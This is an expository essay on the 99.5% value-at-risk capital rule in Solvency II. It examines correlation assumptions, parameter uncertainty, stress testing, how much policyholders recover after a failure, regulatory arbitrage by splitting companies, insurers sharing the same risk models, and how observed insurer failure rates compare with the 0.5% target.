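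Operational risk, which covers things like fraud and computer failures, is an exception. The IAIS adds the charge for this risk to the total at the end and describes this as assuming "an absence of correlation" with other risks. But in the formula, adding the charge this way corresponds to a correlation of 1, and a correlation of zero would give a smaller total.

CEIOPS's *Solvency II Calibration Paper* (2010) describes a deeper problem with the formula, which is exact only if losses follow a normal distribution or a close relative of it. Insurance losses are usually lopsided, and reinsurance often cuts off the largest ones. CEIOPS illustrates this with two independent risks, each with a loss capped at 0.2. Each reaches the cap in about 2% of years, so each has a 99.5% VaR of 0.2. With a correlation of zero, which seems right for independent risks, the formula gives a total of 0.28. CEIOPS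 found by simulation that the true figure is about 0.34. The formula gives that figure only with a correlation of 0.445, even though the risks are independent. If the cap is 0.3 instead, the formula needs a negative correlation to give the true figure.

The 2008 crisis had also shown that risks could suddenly become correlated. That year, an index of world share prices fell by 40%, American house prices fell by 19% and the pound lost 24% against the euro, while interest rates on company debt rose far above those on government debt. CEIOPS proposed higher correlations for several pairs of market risks. Respondents to its consultation objected that a single crisis was a poor statistical basis and asked for an analysis over a longer period.

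CEIOPS then tested its proposal on a typical European insurer with 12 years of market data, the longest period for which it had figures for all the main risks. In the data, spreading investments across different risks cut the capital needed for market risk by 17.3%, and the proposed correlations gave a reduction of 16%. The close match is reassuring, but 12 years is a very short period for estimating correlations. If two normally distributed risks have a measured correlation of 0.25 over 12 separate years, the 95% confidence interval for their true correlation runs from about −0.38 to 0.72, which covers nearly all of the IAIS's scale from "negative" to "high".

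### What ten observations can support

Even if losses are normally distributed, ten years of data give only an estimate of their standard deviation, a problem statisticians call parameter uncertainty. If those years were calm, the estimate will be too low, and the insurer will hold too little capital.

Suppose an insurer has ten independent yearly results from a normal distribution. It calculates their mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$ and sets its limit at $\bar{x} + 2.58s$. The chance that next year's loss $X$ exceeds the limit would be 0.5% if $\bar{x}$ and $s$ were the true values. Because they are estimates, the quantity

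$$T = \frac{X - \bar{x}}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/10}}$$

follows Student's t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal curve. The loss exceeds the limit when $T$ is greater than $2.58/\sqrt{1.1}$, or about 2.46, and the probability of that is about 1.8%. An insurer that believes it is protected against a one-in-200 year is really protected against a one-in-55 year.

To get back to 0.5%, the insurer has to use a larger multiple of $s$. The table gives the right multiple for different amounts of data.

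| Years of data | Chance of exceeding a limit of 2.58$s$ above the mean | Multiple of $s$ that gives 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% | 3.41 |
| 20 | 1.1% | 2.93 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 2.71 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 2.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.5% | 2.58 |

The 1.8% is an average over all the ten-year records that the insurer could have had. About one insurer in ten would get an $s$ of no more than 68% of the true standard deviation, and another one in ten would get an $s$ at least 28% too high. If both estimated the mean correctly, the first would have a 4% or greater chance of exceeding the limit, and the second would have a chance of 0.05% or less. Neither could tell from its own records whether its $s$ was too low or too high.

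This correction makes the IAIS's margins look more reasonable. If Japan's 6% came from ten independent observations, the corrected figure would be 7.9%, well below the 10% the IAIS adopted. On the same assumption, the original 10% for other developed markets would become 13.2%, slightly more than the 12.5% in the rule. The IAIS collected data from several insurers, which helps, but one epidemic can raise all their claims in the same year, so ten insurers over ten years do not provide 100 independent observations.

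Insurers with internal models face the same problem in a more complicated form. Fröhlich and Weng (2018), in *Parameter uncertainty and reserve risk under Solvency II*, studied the risk that old claims cost more than the insurer has set aside for them. An insurer estimates this risk from a table showing how the total paid on each past year's claims grew over time. Fröhlich and Weng chose the true parameters of an imaginary business and generated 100,000 random claims histories from them. For each history, they calculated a 99.5% capital requirement as an insurer would, simulated the following year, and checked whether the capital covered the loss.

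They tested three methods, each with two versions of the model that differ in how the variability of claims depends on their size.

| Method | Share of cases where capital was enough | Chance of a larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the estimates as the true values | 98.0% to 98.1% | About 1 in 50 |
| Bootstrapping | 99.1% to 99.2% | About 1 in 110 to 1 in 120 |
| Adjusted inversion method | 99.5% | About 1 in 200 |

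Bootstrapping, which they describe as the usual practice, reshuffles the past deviations to create many alternative histories and re-estimates the parameters from each. This shows how far estimates scatter around a known true value, but the insurer knows only its estimate and wants to know how far away the true value might be.

The inversion method works backwards from the estimate. In the simplest case, where the mean is known to be zero, the estimated variance from $n$ observations equals the true variance multiplied by a random factor:

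$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \sigma^2 \times \frac{M}{n}$$

$M$ is the sum of $n$ squared standard normal numbers, so its distribution is known although its value is not. Fröhlich and Weng rearrange the equation to get $\sigma^2 = n\hat{\sigma}^2/M$ and draw many random values of $M$ to get a range of plausible true variances. Very small draws of $M$ give very large variances, which raise the capital requirement. In the simple case, the resulting capital covers the loss with a probability of exactly 99.5%. For a full table of claims, the method gives too much capital, so they add a correction factor, which they also have to estimate.

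On a published set of real claims, with about €2.24 million set aside, the capital requirement is roughly €192,000 if the insurer ignores parameter uncertainty, €216,000 with bootstrapping and €227,000 with the adjusted method. The adjusted method therefore requires 18 or 19 per cent more capital than ignoring the uncertainty, a modest increase for bringing the chance of a larger loss from one in 50 back to one in 200. But Fröhlich and Weng simulated their claims histories from the same normal model they then fitted, so they corrected for wrong parameters but not for a wrong model. They acknowledge that insurers rarely use this model and that the question is still open for the models insurers do use.

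More data may not solve the problem when losses are very uneven. *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009) simulates a firm with an average of ten operational losses a year, most of them small and a few enormous. Even with 40 years of data, ignoring parameter uncertainty biases the estimated one-in-1,000 loss by about 10%. According to the paper, the effect should be small for frequent small losses, because firms have plenty of data on them.

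### Can anyone check the answer?

All these corrections assume that the distribution has the right shape. In *Insurance Regulation*, a Society of Actuaries newsletter article, Frezal (2017) argues that nobody can know whether it does, and that the one-in-200 figure is therefore not a scientific measurement.

His main point is that ordinary years and crises can have different causes. A dozen observations show how much results vary in ordinary years, and extending the curve to one in 200 assumes that the same process produces extreme losses. He gives the example of a stock market crash. A 50% fall might cause panic selling that takes the loss to 80%, so the true curve would have a bump at 80%. Or the authorities might suspend trading and put money into the economy, so that larger falls almost never happen. Both outcomes are plausible and consistent with the same ten years of data.

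He adds that the figure can't be falsified. Suppose an insurer's real chance of exceeding its limit is 1.8% a year, as in the ten-year example. It has an 83% chance of staying within the limit for the next ten years, compared with 95% if the annual chance is 0.5%, so a decade within the limit is very weak evidence that the model is right. Records of failures across the industry are more informative, but they test the system as a whole and not one insurer's estimate.

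Frezal has a good case for financial markets. CEIOPS found that the extra interest companies pay over governments was fairly stable from one year to the next, except for two sudden jumps in 12 years. An actuary who fitted a normal curve to the quiet years would have judged those jumps nearly impossible. His case is weaker for motor insurance. A large motor insurer's yearly claims are the sum of many mostly unrelated accidents, and such sums roughly follow a normal curve for mathematical reasons that don't depend on the insurer's records. Even in motor insurance, a court ruling can raise the cost of every injury at once. Frezal's argument applies most strongly to events with no precedent, so it also matters for estimates of catastrophe from frontier AI.

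According to Frezal, defenders of these methods say they are imperfect but better than nothing. A better defence is that a capital rule can be useful even if its probability is wrong. If every insurer has to apply the same 40% fall in share prices, an insurer with twice as many shares as another needs twice as much capital for them, whether a 40% fall is a one-in-50 or a one-in-500 event. The supervisor can compare the two, and each insurer's managers know how much more capital they will need if they buy more shares.

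The common convention also gives insurers a reason to collect evidence. The IAIS at first provisionally assumed that the rate at which customers cancel their life policies could rise or fall by 40%. It lowered the figure to 20% for Japanese business after insurers produced ten years of data pointing to between 12% and 20%, and kept 40% for regions without enough data. A regulator that relied only on its general impression of each company would have had less reason to change its mind.

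However, the convention ranks insurers reliably only when they use the same stresses. Suppose two insurers have true standard deviations of 10 and 12, and each estimates its own from ten years of results. The riskier insurer will look safer about 30% of the time. Even common stresses can rank insurers wrongly if some are too mild and others too severe, because an insurer can look safe by concentrating on the risks that the rules underestimate. So this defence supports the standard formula better than internal models. It also supports using a common figure without showing that the figure corresponds to one in 200.

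Frezal wants supervisors to pay more attention to qualitative judgement and researchers to state their margins of error. The second suggestion seems easy to adopt. An insurer that reported "between 22 and 35" instead of "25.8" would give its supervisor a better idea of what the insurer knows, although the supervisor would still have to pick one number to enforce.

### Probability targets and stress tests after 2008

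The financial crisis led regulators to reconsider an older alternative, the plain stress test. In this test, a supervisor describes an event, such as a 25% fall in share prices, without stating how likely it is, and asks whether the insurer would survive it. British life insurers had faced such tests since 1985. The stresses in the standard formula are similar, except that regulators attach a probability to each one.

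Those probabilities looked doubtful after 2008. That year a group of actuaries told the Institute of Actuaries in London that a one-in-200 fall in share prices could be anything from 35% to 75%, depending on the curve they fitted to past returns. The fall assumed in drafts of Solvency II also changed, although the target was 99.5% throughout. The assumed fall was 40% in the 2006 impact study and 32% in the fourth study, and by 2010 CEIOPS was using 45% or 60%, depending on the type of share.

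A stress test avoids this argument because it does not estimate how often a loss will occur. Directors can understand and dispute it, which is hard to do with thousands of simulated scenarios. It also removes the need to estimate correlations, because whoever writes the scenario decides what happens to shares, property and interest rates together.

Stress tests used before the 2008 financial crisis were often too mild. From 2004 the FSA made large British life insurers test the combined effect of a 20% change in share prices, a 12.5% change in property values and a change of about a sixth in long-term interest rates. It intended this scenario to match a 99.5% standard for a typical insurer. British share prices fell by about 33% in 2008, and many banks admitted that their stress tests had not been designed for such extreme markets.

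Stress tests also need a model of the insurer's business to work out what the event would cost, and such models contain mistakes. One British life insurer reported surplus assets of £1,346 million at the end of 2007, and changes to its model and methods removed £341 million of that the following year. An error of that size would distort a stress test as well as a VaR, though a stress test has fewer parts where errors could go unnoticed because it needs no probabilities.

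Stress tests are therefore a good check on a probability target but a poor replacement for it, because they don't help a regulator decide how severe the event should be. A regulator who requires insurers to survive a 40% fall in share prices, but not a 60% fall, already has a rough idea of how likely each one is, even if it isn't written down. Writing down the 99.5% target lets other people challenge it.

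Some of the newer tests reduce this dependence on the regulator's choice. One option is to replay a real disaster, such as the market falls of 1974 or 1987, which is at least known to be possible. After the crisis the FSA proposed "reverse stress testing", in which a firm assumes it has failed and works back to the events that could have caused the failure. A reverse test may uncover a danger missing from the firm's model, such as a sudden demand for cash from its trading partners, but the firm still has to judge whether that danger is likely enough to be worth paying to avoid.

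## What does a limit on the probability of ruin leave out?

The 0.5% limit on an insurer's annual probability of insolvency does not account for how much of their claims customers would still receive if the insurer failed. Even a perfect estimate of the insurer's one-in-200 loss would not show this.

### How much policyholders lose

Suppose two insurers each have assets of €125.8 million and technical provisions of €100 million. Each then has own funds of €25.8 million, exactly equal to its SCR, and a 0.5% chance of ruin in the coming year. One insures cars across a whole country and fails when accidents and repair costs are unusually high. The other insures houses on a single stretch of coast and fails when a hurricane hits that coast.

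| | Motor insurer | Hurricane insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ruin in a year | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Assets at failure | 125.8 | 125.8 |
| Owed to policyholders at failure | 132.4 | 629 |
| Share of claims paid | 95% | 20% |
| Claims left unpaid | 6.6 | 503.2 |
| Average unpaid claims per year | 0.03 | 2.5 |

A customer with a claim of €10,000 gets €9,500 from the motor insurer and €2,000 from the hurricane insurer. The total left unpaid is 76 times larger at the hurricane insurer, because it owes more as well as paying a smaller share. (Legal and administrative costs, which the example ignores, would reduce both payments.)

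Solvency II requires the same capital from the motor insurer and the hurricane insurer, because VaR ignores how bad the worst 0.5% of cases are. The 99.5% TVaR, which is the average loss in those cases, would be 32.4 for the motor insurer and 529 for the hurricane insurer. Shareholders lose 25.8 either way, so they have no reason to care about the difference.

### Moving losses beyond the 0.5% point

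An insurer's owners could exploit this gap. Weber (2017), in *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet*, proves that they can reduce their total capital requirement by splitting the business into legally separate companies and writing contracts that allocate losses among them. Each company must meet the 0.5% limit on its own.

Suppose that the owners of the invented insurer from the first section, whose yearly result has a standard deviation of 10, split it into 20 companies. In the worst 10% of years, the business loses more than 12.8. The owners divide those years into 20 slices, each with a probability of 0.5%, and assign one to each company, which bears all of the loss above 12.8 in its slice. One company also keeps the rest of the business's results, including the first 12.8 of any loss, so it needs capital of 12.8. The other 19 each have a 99.5% chance of losing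 nothing, so their VaR is zero. The group now needs 12.8 in total, half of the 25.8 needed before.

| Number of companies | Total capital required | Chance that the group's loss exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.8 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 23.3 | 1% |
| 5 | 19.6 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 16.4 | 5% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 10% |
| 50 | 6.7 | 25% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |

With 200 companies, the slices cover every possible year. If there is a limit to how good a year can be, the group then needs only as much capital as if the best possible year were certain. The business is as risky as before. When a year falls in a company's slice, that company has to pay out of the assets that back its own policies, so its customers bear the loss.

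Solvency II supervisors normally test a group on its combined balance sheet, which prevents this. Weber thinks owners could avoid the group test by placing some companies outside the European Economic Area and arranging the ownership so that they don't legally count as a group. He also cites research suggesting that unrelated insurers could arrive at the same split just by trading with each other. Even a group that passes the combined test can let one subsidiary fail and keep the profits of the others, so he wants group members to be liable for each other's debts.

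His result shows that the rule permits this, not that any insurer has done it. The contracts would have to depend on the group's own balance sheet, which its managers can influence, and he leaves it to later research to find versions that outsiders would accept. A rule based on TVaR would remove the incentive to split the group, because the TVaRs of the separate companies never add up to less than the TVaR of the whole.

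### Limits on recovery

TVaR still doesn't guarantee that policyholders recover much after a failure. *Capital Requirements and Claims Recovery* (Munari, Weber and Wilhelmy, 2021) describes a company that owes 1 in ordinary years and 100 in a disaster. If the limit is 0.5%, the disaster has a probability of 0.25%. The company can choose to have any amount $k$ up to 100 in the disaster, which leaves it with assets of $101-k$ in ordinary years. After paying claims, it has $100-k$ left for shareholders in ordinary years and nothing in the disaster, so the shareholders choose $k=0$ and policyholders recover nothing in the disaster.

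The company passes the VaR test because the disaster has a probability below 0.5%. It also passes a 99.5% TVaR test, because the worst 0.5% of cases are half disasters, with a loss of 100, and half ordinary years, with a gain of 100, so the average is zero.

The terms in this example are harsh, since each euro in the disaster costs a euro in ordinary years, which are 399 times as likely as the disaster. Real reinsurance against rare events is much cheaper. But cheaper cover wouldn't remove the shareholders' incentive, because money that arrives in the disaster goes to policyholders.

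Munari and colleagues prove that this is a general weakness. A company that passes either test at 99.5% has at least a 99.5% chance of paying its claims in full. Neither test guarantees a higher probability that policyholders recover at least 80% of their claims, or even 1%, because both tests use only the difference between assets and obligations. If a company owes 100 and falls short by 5, policyholders recover 95% of their claims. If it owes 6.25 and falls short by the same amount, they recover 20%.

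Their alternative, Recovery Value-at-Risk, sets a separate probability limit for each fraction of claims recovered. Let $A_1$ be the insurer's assets in a year's time and $L_1$ its obligations. For every fraction $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the regulator chooses an accepted probability $\gamma(\lambda)$ and requires

$$P(A_1 < \lambda L_1) \le \gamma(\lambda)$$

The accepted probability is smaller for smaller fractions, so policyholders can be more certain of getting half their money than of getting all of it. If $\gamma$ is 0.5% for every fraction, the rule is the same as the VaR test. The risk measure itself is the smallest amount of money $m$ that the insurer would have to add to its assets to meet every limit:

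$$\mathrm{RecVaR}_\gamma = \inf\{m : P(A_1 + m < \lambda L_1) \le \gamma(\lambda)\ \text{for every}\ \lambda\}$$

A regulator would probably set only a few limits. Suppose it accepts a 0.5% chance that an insurer pays less than 100% of its claims and a 0.1% chance that it pays less than 80%. The motor insurer already meets both limits. The hurricane insurer has a 0.5% chance of paying only 20% of its claims. To meet the second limit, it would need assets of 503 after the hurricane, four times what it would have now. Alternatively, it could buy reinsurance or insure fewer houses.

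The same two limits would make the shareholders in the disaster example choose $k=80$, and policyholders would recover 80%. This result depends on the disaster's 0.25% probability being above the limit on the probability of paying less than 80%. If the regulator set that limit at 0.3%, the shareholders could go back to $k=0$. A version by Munari and colleagues that uses TVaR at each step would still force them to keep about 75 for the disaster.

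Someone still has to choose $\gamma$. Munari and colleagues suggest picking a benchmark company and setting the limits so that its capital requirement stays the same as under the existing rules. They call the choice of benchmark a political decision. Suppose the benchmark is the invented insurer, with normally distributed results and obligations that average 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Their formula allows it about a one-in-5,400 chance of paying less than 90% of claims and a one-in-280,000 chance of paying less than 80%, a probability too small for any insurer's records to confirm.

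They also compared their measure with the current rules on simulated balance sheets, using limits of 0.1% to 0.25% on the chance that a company pays less than 80% to 90% of its obligations. Their measure usually required more capital than Solvency II or the Swiss test. The gap was widest when assets and obligations tended to rise and fall together, because a company then appears best protected and the current rules require the least capital.

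### What one year misses

Solvency II limits the probability of insolvency over one year, although an insurer that covers workplace diseases or pays pensions may owe money for decades. A one-year limit is reasonable if the insurer recognises bad news as it arrives and can then raise more capital or pass its obligations to another company.

Suppose an insurer values its old claims at 100, but they will cost 140. It reports own funds of 30 and meets its SCR of 25.8, although it is already insolvent by 10. If the extra cost emerges at 4 a year over ten years, no single year's loss looks alarming. Reported own funds fall below the SCR at the end of the second year, when they are 22 and the insurer still has 32 of losses to come that it doesn't know about.

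A bad year can also make later years look worse. Munroe, Zehnwirth and Goldenberg (2018), in *Solvency capital requirement and the claims development result*, give the example of an insurer that expects to pay €7.14 million on old claims over ten years. The standard deviation of the total is €310,000, compared with about €143,000 if the years were independent. It is higher because the insurer forecasts every year from the same estimated parameters, so an error in them affects all ten.

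If payments follow a normal curve, there is a one-in-200 chance that the first year costs at least about €194,000 more than expected. When the insurer then re-estimates the remaining years, there is a one-in-200 chance that its forecast of the total rises by €582,000 or more. Munroe and colleagues consider capital based on the €194,000 too low, because it pays for the bad year but not for the higher forecasts that follow. They think capital based on the €582,000 is too high, because it gives the insurer too little credit for spreading its risk over several years.

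The calculation assumes that the insurer's model is still right after the bad year. It leaves out the case in which new data call the model into question, because correcting the model requires outside information. Asbestos claims were such a case, and a one-year calculation based on the old model would have given insurers little warning.

Malinovskii (2020), in *Value-at-Risk Substitute for Non-Ruin Capital Is Fallacious and Redundant*, objects that a year-end test also misses insurers that become insolvent during the year but recover by the end of it. By his formulas, a large insurer that breaks even on average and just meets the 0.5% test has about a 1% chance of being insolvent at some point during the year. The invented insurer would need capital of 28.1 instead of 25.8 to lower that chance to 0.5%. These temporary insolvencies probably matter less to policyholders than his title suggests,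 because an insurer that recovers by year-end can still pay its claims unless someone closes it first.

The assumption about transferring obligations is more serious. An insurer that loses exactly its SCR should still have assets equal to its technical provisions, and so be able to pay another company to take over its policies. But insurers calculate the risk margin in those provisions by applying a fixed rate to the capital that the new owner would need. The invented insurer's margin was 5. If investors demanded twice the usual return after a market crash, the new owner would need a margin of 10, and an insurer left with exactly its provisions would be 5 short even if its claims had not changed. A year bad enough to ruin one insurer might also leave the others unable to take over its policies at any price.

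### Failing together

In 1693, French ships attacked an Anglo-Dutch convoy of about 400 merchant ships, and 33 underwriters went bankrupt. A significant part of the insurance market had covered the same convoy and underestimated the danger. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) uses this case to introduce a modern version of the problem, in which many insurers rely on the same risk model.

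One simulation models a market with 20,000 insurable properties spread over four regions. A catastrophe hits each region about once every 33 years on average, and a few catastrophes are far more destructive than the rest. Insurers and reinsurers enter the market, set aside capital, pay claims and sometimes go bankrupt. Each company uses a risk model to calculate a 99.5% VaR and tries to hold a multiple of that amount in capital, twice the VaR in the main version.

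The risk models in the simulation are all equally wrong: each underestimates the danger in one region by a factor of two and overestimates it in the other three. Heinrich and colleagues simulated the market with one, two, three or four models, shared equally among the companies. They ran each version 400 times, for 4,000 months per run, with the same catastrophes in all four versions. The table counts the events in which more than 10% of companies failed.

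| Risk models in use | Capital of twice the VaR | The same, without reinsurers | Capital equal to the VaR | The same, without reinsurers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 | 21,928 |
| Two | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 | 12,699 |
| Three | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 | 7,952 |
| Four | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 | 5,441 |

In the main version, using four models instead of one cut the number of these large events by 63%, from about 10.5 per run to 3.9. The total number of bankruptcy events hardly changed. When all companies use one model, they all hold too little capital for the same region, and a catastrophe there hits them together. With four models, only a quarter of them hold too little for that region.

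Extra capital helped even more than variety. With a single model, doubling capital cut the number of large events by 81%. Reinsurance had mixed effects. It spreads losses, but a reinsurer that fails can bring down the insurers that depend on it. With two or more models, there were more large events with reinsurers than without.

The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. Heinrich and colleagues did not fit the simulation to data from a real market, and they deliberately made the models equally good. In reality one model may be better than its rivals, and telling some insurers to use a worse one would have a drawback that the simulation leaves out. The simulated insurers also hold capital against single catastrophes rather than a whole year's losses, so they go bankrupt more often than they would under Solvency II.

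Real insurers do share models. In a survey by the Bermuda Monetary Authority, which Heinrich and colleagues reproduce, 59% of insurers and reinsurers used just one catastrophe model in 2017, up from 39% in 2011. All of them used a model from RMS, AIR or both. Heinrich and colleagues partly blame Solvency II, arguing that its strict standards for models encourage insurers to buy them from specialists. The survey doesn't test that explanation, and Bermuda has its own insurance rules. The Solvency II standard formula raises a similar concern, because if one of its stresses is too mild, every insurer that uses the formula will hold too little capital for the same risk.

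A limit on each insurer's chance of ruin therefore doesn't determine how often many fail at once. On average, one of the 200 insurers in the first section fails each year, however closely their failures are linked. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least 20 insurers fail in the same year is less than one in a billion billion. If the insurers instead form ten groups of 20, each covering a different stretch of coast, and all the insurers in a group fail together, the chance is 4.9%.

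To limit the chance of losing a tenth of the industry, a supervisor would need a separate rule for the industry as a whole. The supervisor would also need to know which companies have the same exposures and use the same models, and no insurer can work that out from its own balance sheet.

### Where VaR is good enough

VaR works well when losses just beyond the one-in-200 point aren't much larger than the one-in-200 loss itself. If the invented insurer starts with own funds of 25.8 and its results follow a normal curve, its average loss in the worst 0.5% of years is 28.9. The average shortfall in those years is only 3.1, so policyholders recover about 97% of what they are owed. Limiting the chance of ruin for an insurer like this also, in effect, limits the damage. If its losses build up gradually, supervisors have a good chance of stepping in before the money runs out.

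Severity is much harder to estimate for insurers whose rare losses can be enormous. If three actuaries agreed that an insurer's one-in-200 loss is 25.8 but assumed different shapes for the tail, they would disagree widely about rarer losses.

| Assumed tail | One-in-200 loss | One-in-1,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 25.8 | 30.9 |
| Pareto with $a = 3$ | 25.8 | 44.1 |
| Pareto with $a = 2$ | 25.8 | 57.7 |

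Ten or 15 years of records aren't enough to show which model of the tail is right, and a 0.1% limit on low recoveries depends on that model far more than a 99.5% VaR does. An insurer would also have to model how its assets and obligations move together in extreme years, which Munari and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. Insurers with internal models would have a strong incentive to choose the thinnest tail their supervisor would accept.

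VaR is also less sensitive than TVaR to individual extreme results. Weber, who wants regulators to abandon VaR, notes that it scores better on a standard measure of robustness, which is how little an answer changes when the data change slightly. If an insurer simulates 10,000 years of losses from the Pareto distribution with $a=3$, its estimate of the 99.5% VaR will typically be off by about 5% and its estimate of the TVaR by about 9%. Running more simulations would shrink both errors but wouldn't show whether 3 is the right value of $a$.

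These are good reasons not to base the whole capital rule on the extreme tail, but they don't help the hurricane insurer's customers. A supervisor could protect them by limiting the loss directly, for instance by capping how much the insurer may owe after any one storm or requiring reinsurance up to the cost of a specified disaster. The supervisor would have to choose the size of that disaster, but wouldn't need to calculate the probability of a worse one.

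## Do insurers fail as rarely as the rules intend?

Europe has about 3,900 insurers, according to Scorgie's *Unnecessary and expensive*. If each held exactly its SCR, and the calculations behind the SCR were right, about 20 would become insolvent in an average year. European supervisors and American rating analysts have counted failures for long enough to attempt a comparison, though neither group was trying to test the 0.5% figure.

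### European failures

In 2014, EIOPA began building a database of troubled insurers. Its report *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2021) covers 219 cases from 31 countries between 1999 and 2020. EIOPA counts an insurer as failed when it is no longer viable and has no reasonable prospect of recovering. It also counts a surviving insurer as failed if the insurer needed public money or a guarantee scheme, or if its customers lost anything. A near miss is an insurer that would not have survived in its existing form without the supervisor's intervention, but recovered without outside funds or losses to customers.

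Scorgie, who works for the industry's federation and was arguing against new EU rules on failing insurers, counts 93 actual insolvencies among the 219 cases. Across 3,900 companies over 21 years, that is 0.11% a year, less than a quarter of 0.5%.

This figure is almost certainly too low. EIOPA initially asked each national supervisor for its five most economically significant cases from the past ten to fifteen years, so a country with twelve failures would have reported five. Five cases in fifteen years is 0.33 a year, close to Scorgie's average of 0.35 troubled insurers per country per year. That average probably depends more on EIOPA's questionnaire than on how often insurers got into trouble.

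EIOPA collected later cases more thoroughly. According to EIOPA's *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2018), supervisors should have reported most of the cases from 2015 and 2016. Its breakdown by year implies 32 cases in those two years, leaving out reinsurers, or about 0.4% of insurers a year. Slightly under half of the cases in the database at that point were failures, which suggests a failure rate of about 0.2%, or eight companies a year. (Scorgie's 3,900 seems to leave out British insurers, whose failures are in the database, so the true rate may be a little lower.)

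### American impairments

AM Best counts impairments, a wider category than insolvencies. An impaired insurer may still pay every claim, as Insurance Times noted when AM Best published its first long-term study.

Insurance Journal (2004) reports AM Best figures showing that an average of 25.6 property and casualty insurers, or 0.80%, became impaired each year over 34 years. The rate was about one in 200 in stable periods and one in 50 in difficult ones. These rates would give the 0.80% average if one year in five were difficult. PropertyCasualty360's *2005 impairments at record low* (2006) gives a rate of 0.32% for 2005, the lowest in 25 years.

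More recently, AM Best counted 433 property and casualty impairments from 2000 to 2024, 370 of which ended in insolvent liquidation. It didn't report how many companies were operating, but the two older reports imply between 3,200 and 3,440. If that range held throughout, the impairment rate was between 0.50% and 0.54% a year. The match with Solvency II's 0.5% target is a coincidence, since American regulators have no overall target.

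Insurers with AM Best ratings, including life insurers, had an average impairment rate of 0.64% from 1977 to 2014, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *A.M. Best Special Report*. AM Best's *Best's Commentary* reports that insurers rated A or above had an average fifteen-year impairment rate of 0.3% for periods starting in 2001 or later, down from 3.9% for earlier periods.

| Insurers | Period | Event | Rate per year | Source |
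|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 2000–2020 | Insolvency | At least 0.11% | Scorgie |
| European | 2015–2016 | Failure | About 0.2% | EIOPA |
| European | 2015–2016 | Failure or near miss | About 0.4% | EIOPA |
| US property and casualty | 1969–2002 | Impairment | 0.80% | Insurance Journal |
| US property and casualty | 2013 | Impairment | 0.43% | Carrier Management |
| US property and casualty | 2000–2024 | Impairment | About 0.5% | AM Best |
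| US, with an AM Best rating | 1977–2014 | Impairment | 0.64% | InsuranceNewsNet |
| US, rated A or above | 15-year periods from 2001 | Impairment | About 0.02% | AM Best |

### Why the comparison is weak

Most of these rates are within a factor of about four of 0.5%, but this supports the rule less than it seems to. The 0.5% applies to an insurer that holds exactly its SCR and gets no help, and hardly any of the companies in the table fit that description.

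Many insurers hold well above the minimum capital, so the failure rate should be far below 0.5% if the models are right. Supervisors also step in early. In EIOPA's database as of 2016, 87 cases had ended in failure and 73 in recovery. If EIOPA's definition of a near miss is taken literally, all 160 would have failed without the supervisors, almost twice as many. Most of the European cases date from before Solvency II, when insurers followed the old percentage rules.

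Small differences in definition change the count a lot. Carrier Management reports that AM Best counted 752 "gross" impairments and 516 "net" impairments among the 5,323 insurers that had ratings between 1977 and 2022. AM Best's description of an impairment has changed too. In 2006, according to PropertyCasualty360, an impairment began with an insurance department's first official action against the company. AM Best now describes it as a public placement into conservation, rehabilitation or liquidation, usually by court order. An unpublicized restriction on a company's business could have counted under the old description and not under the new one.

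Counts made soon after a year ends are also likely to be too low. Carrier Management's count of 2012 impairments among American property and casualty insurers was 17 in March 2013, 22 by January 2014 and 25 by July 2014. AM Best's count of one for 2024 is over a year old, so it is probably fairly settled.

Failure rates among rated insurers can also understate how often insurers fail, because a company that expects a bad rating can leave the rating process before it fails. AM Best lists 22 companies that became impaired because of natural catastrophes in the five years to 2025. Nearly all of them had withdrawn from the rating process beforehand or had never taken part.

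Finally, all these rates count every insurer equally, whatever its size. Over 70% of the non-life insurers in EIOPA's 2018 report had assets below €100 million. If small insurers fail more often than large ones, as some of the research EIOPA cites suggests, a typical customer's insurer is less likely to fail than the average insurer.

### How many firm-years would a test need?

Suppose these problems went away, and a supervisor only wanted to know whether the true rate was 0.5% or half that. A firm-year is one company observed for one year. The supervisor accepts a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is below 0.5%, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if it is really 0.25%. With $p_0$ = 0.5% and $p_1$ = 0.25%, the number of firm-years needed is about

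$$n = \left(\frac{1.64\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}000$$

where 1.64 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that match those two chances. In 4,000 firm-years, a 0.5% rate produces 20 failures on average and a 0.25% rate produces 10. The supervisor could decide that the rate is below 0.5% if there are 12 failures or fewer. That happens about 4% of the time if the rate is 0.5%, and 79% of the time if it is 0.25%. Telling 0.5% from 0.4% would take about 29,000 firm-years.

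Only data from insurers near 100% of their SCR can test the 0.5% failure rate. Europe has 3,900 insurers, but if one in 50 is that close, Europe supplies only 78 useful firm-years a year, and the test takes about 51 years. Supervisors also watch these insurers most closely.

Failures aren't independent, although the formula assumes they are. AM Best found ten impaired American life and health insurers in 2023 and five in 2024. Six of the ten were affiliated health companies, and three of the five were a Connecticut life insurer and its two reinsurance subsidiaries. The 15 impairments were therefore at most eight separate events. Grouping like this makes the variance of the number of failures about 3.4 times as large, so the supervisor would need nearly 14,000 firm-years instead of 4,000.

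Bad years that hit the whole industry are a worse problem, because observing more companies doesn't make the estimate more reliable. An average failure rate of 0.5% could come from a rate of 0.25% in nine years out of ten and 2.75% in the tenth. If bad years came at random, someone who watched the industry for ten years would have a 35% chance of seeing none, and would then measure about 0.25% whether there were 400 insurers or 40,000. Solvency II has applied for only ten full years.

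### The 2008 crisis

Leaving out reinsurers, the 2018 database includes six European insurers that got into trouble in 2007 and 34 that did in 2008. The 2008 figure is probably too low because of the five-case limit. About 37% of life insurance cases from 1999 to 2016 began in 2008 or 2009, compared with 15% of non-life cases. EIOPA thinks the likely reason is that life insurers invest heavily in debt and securities markets, which fell together.

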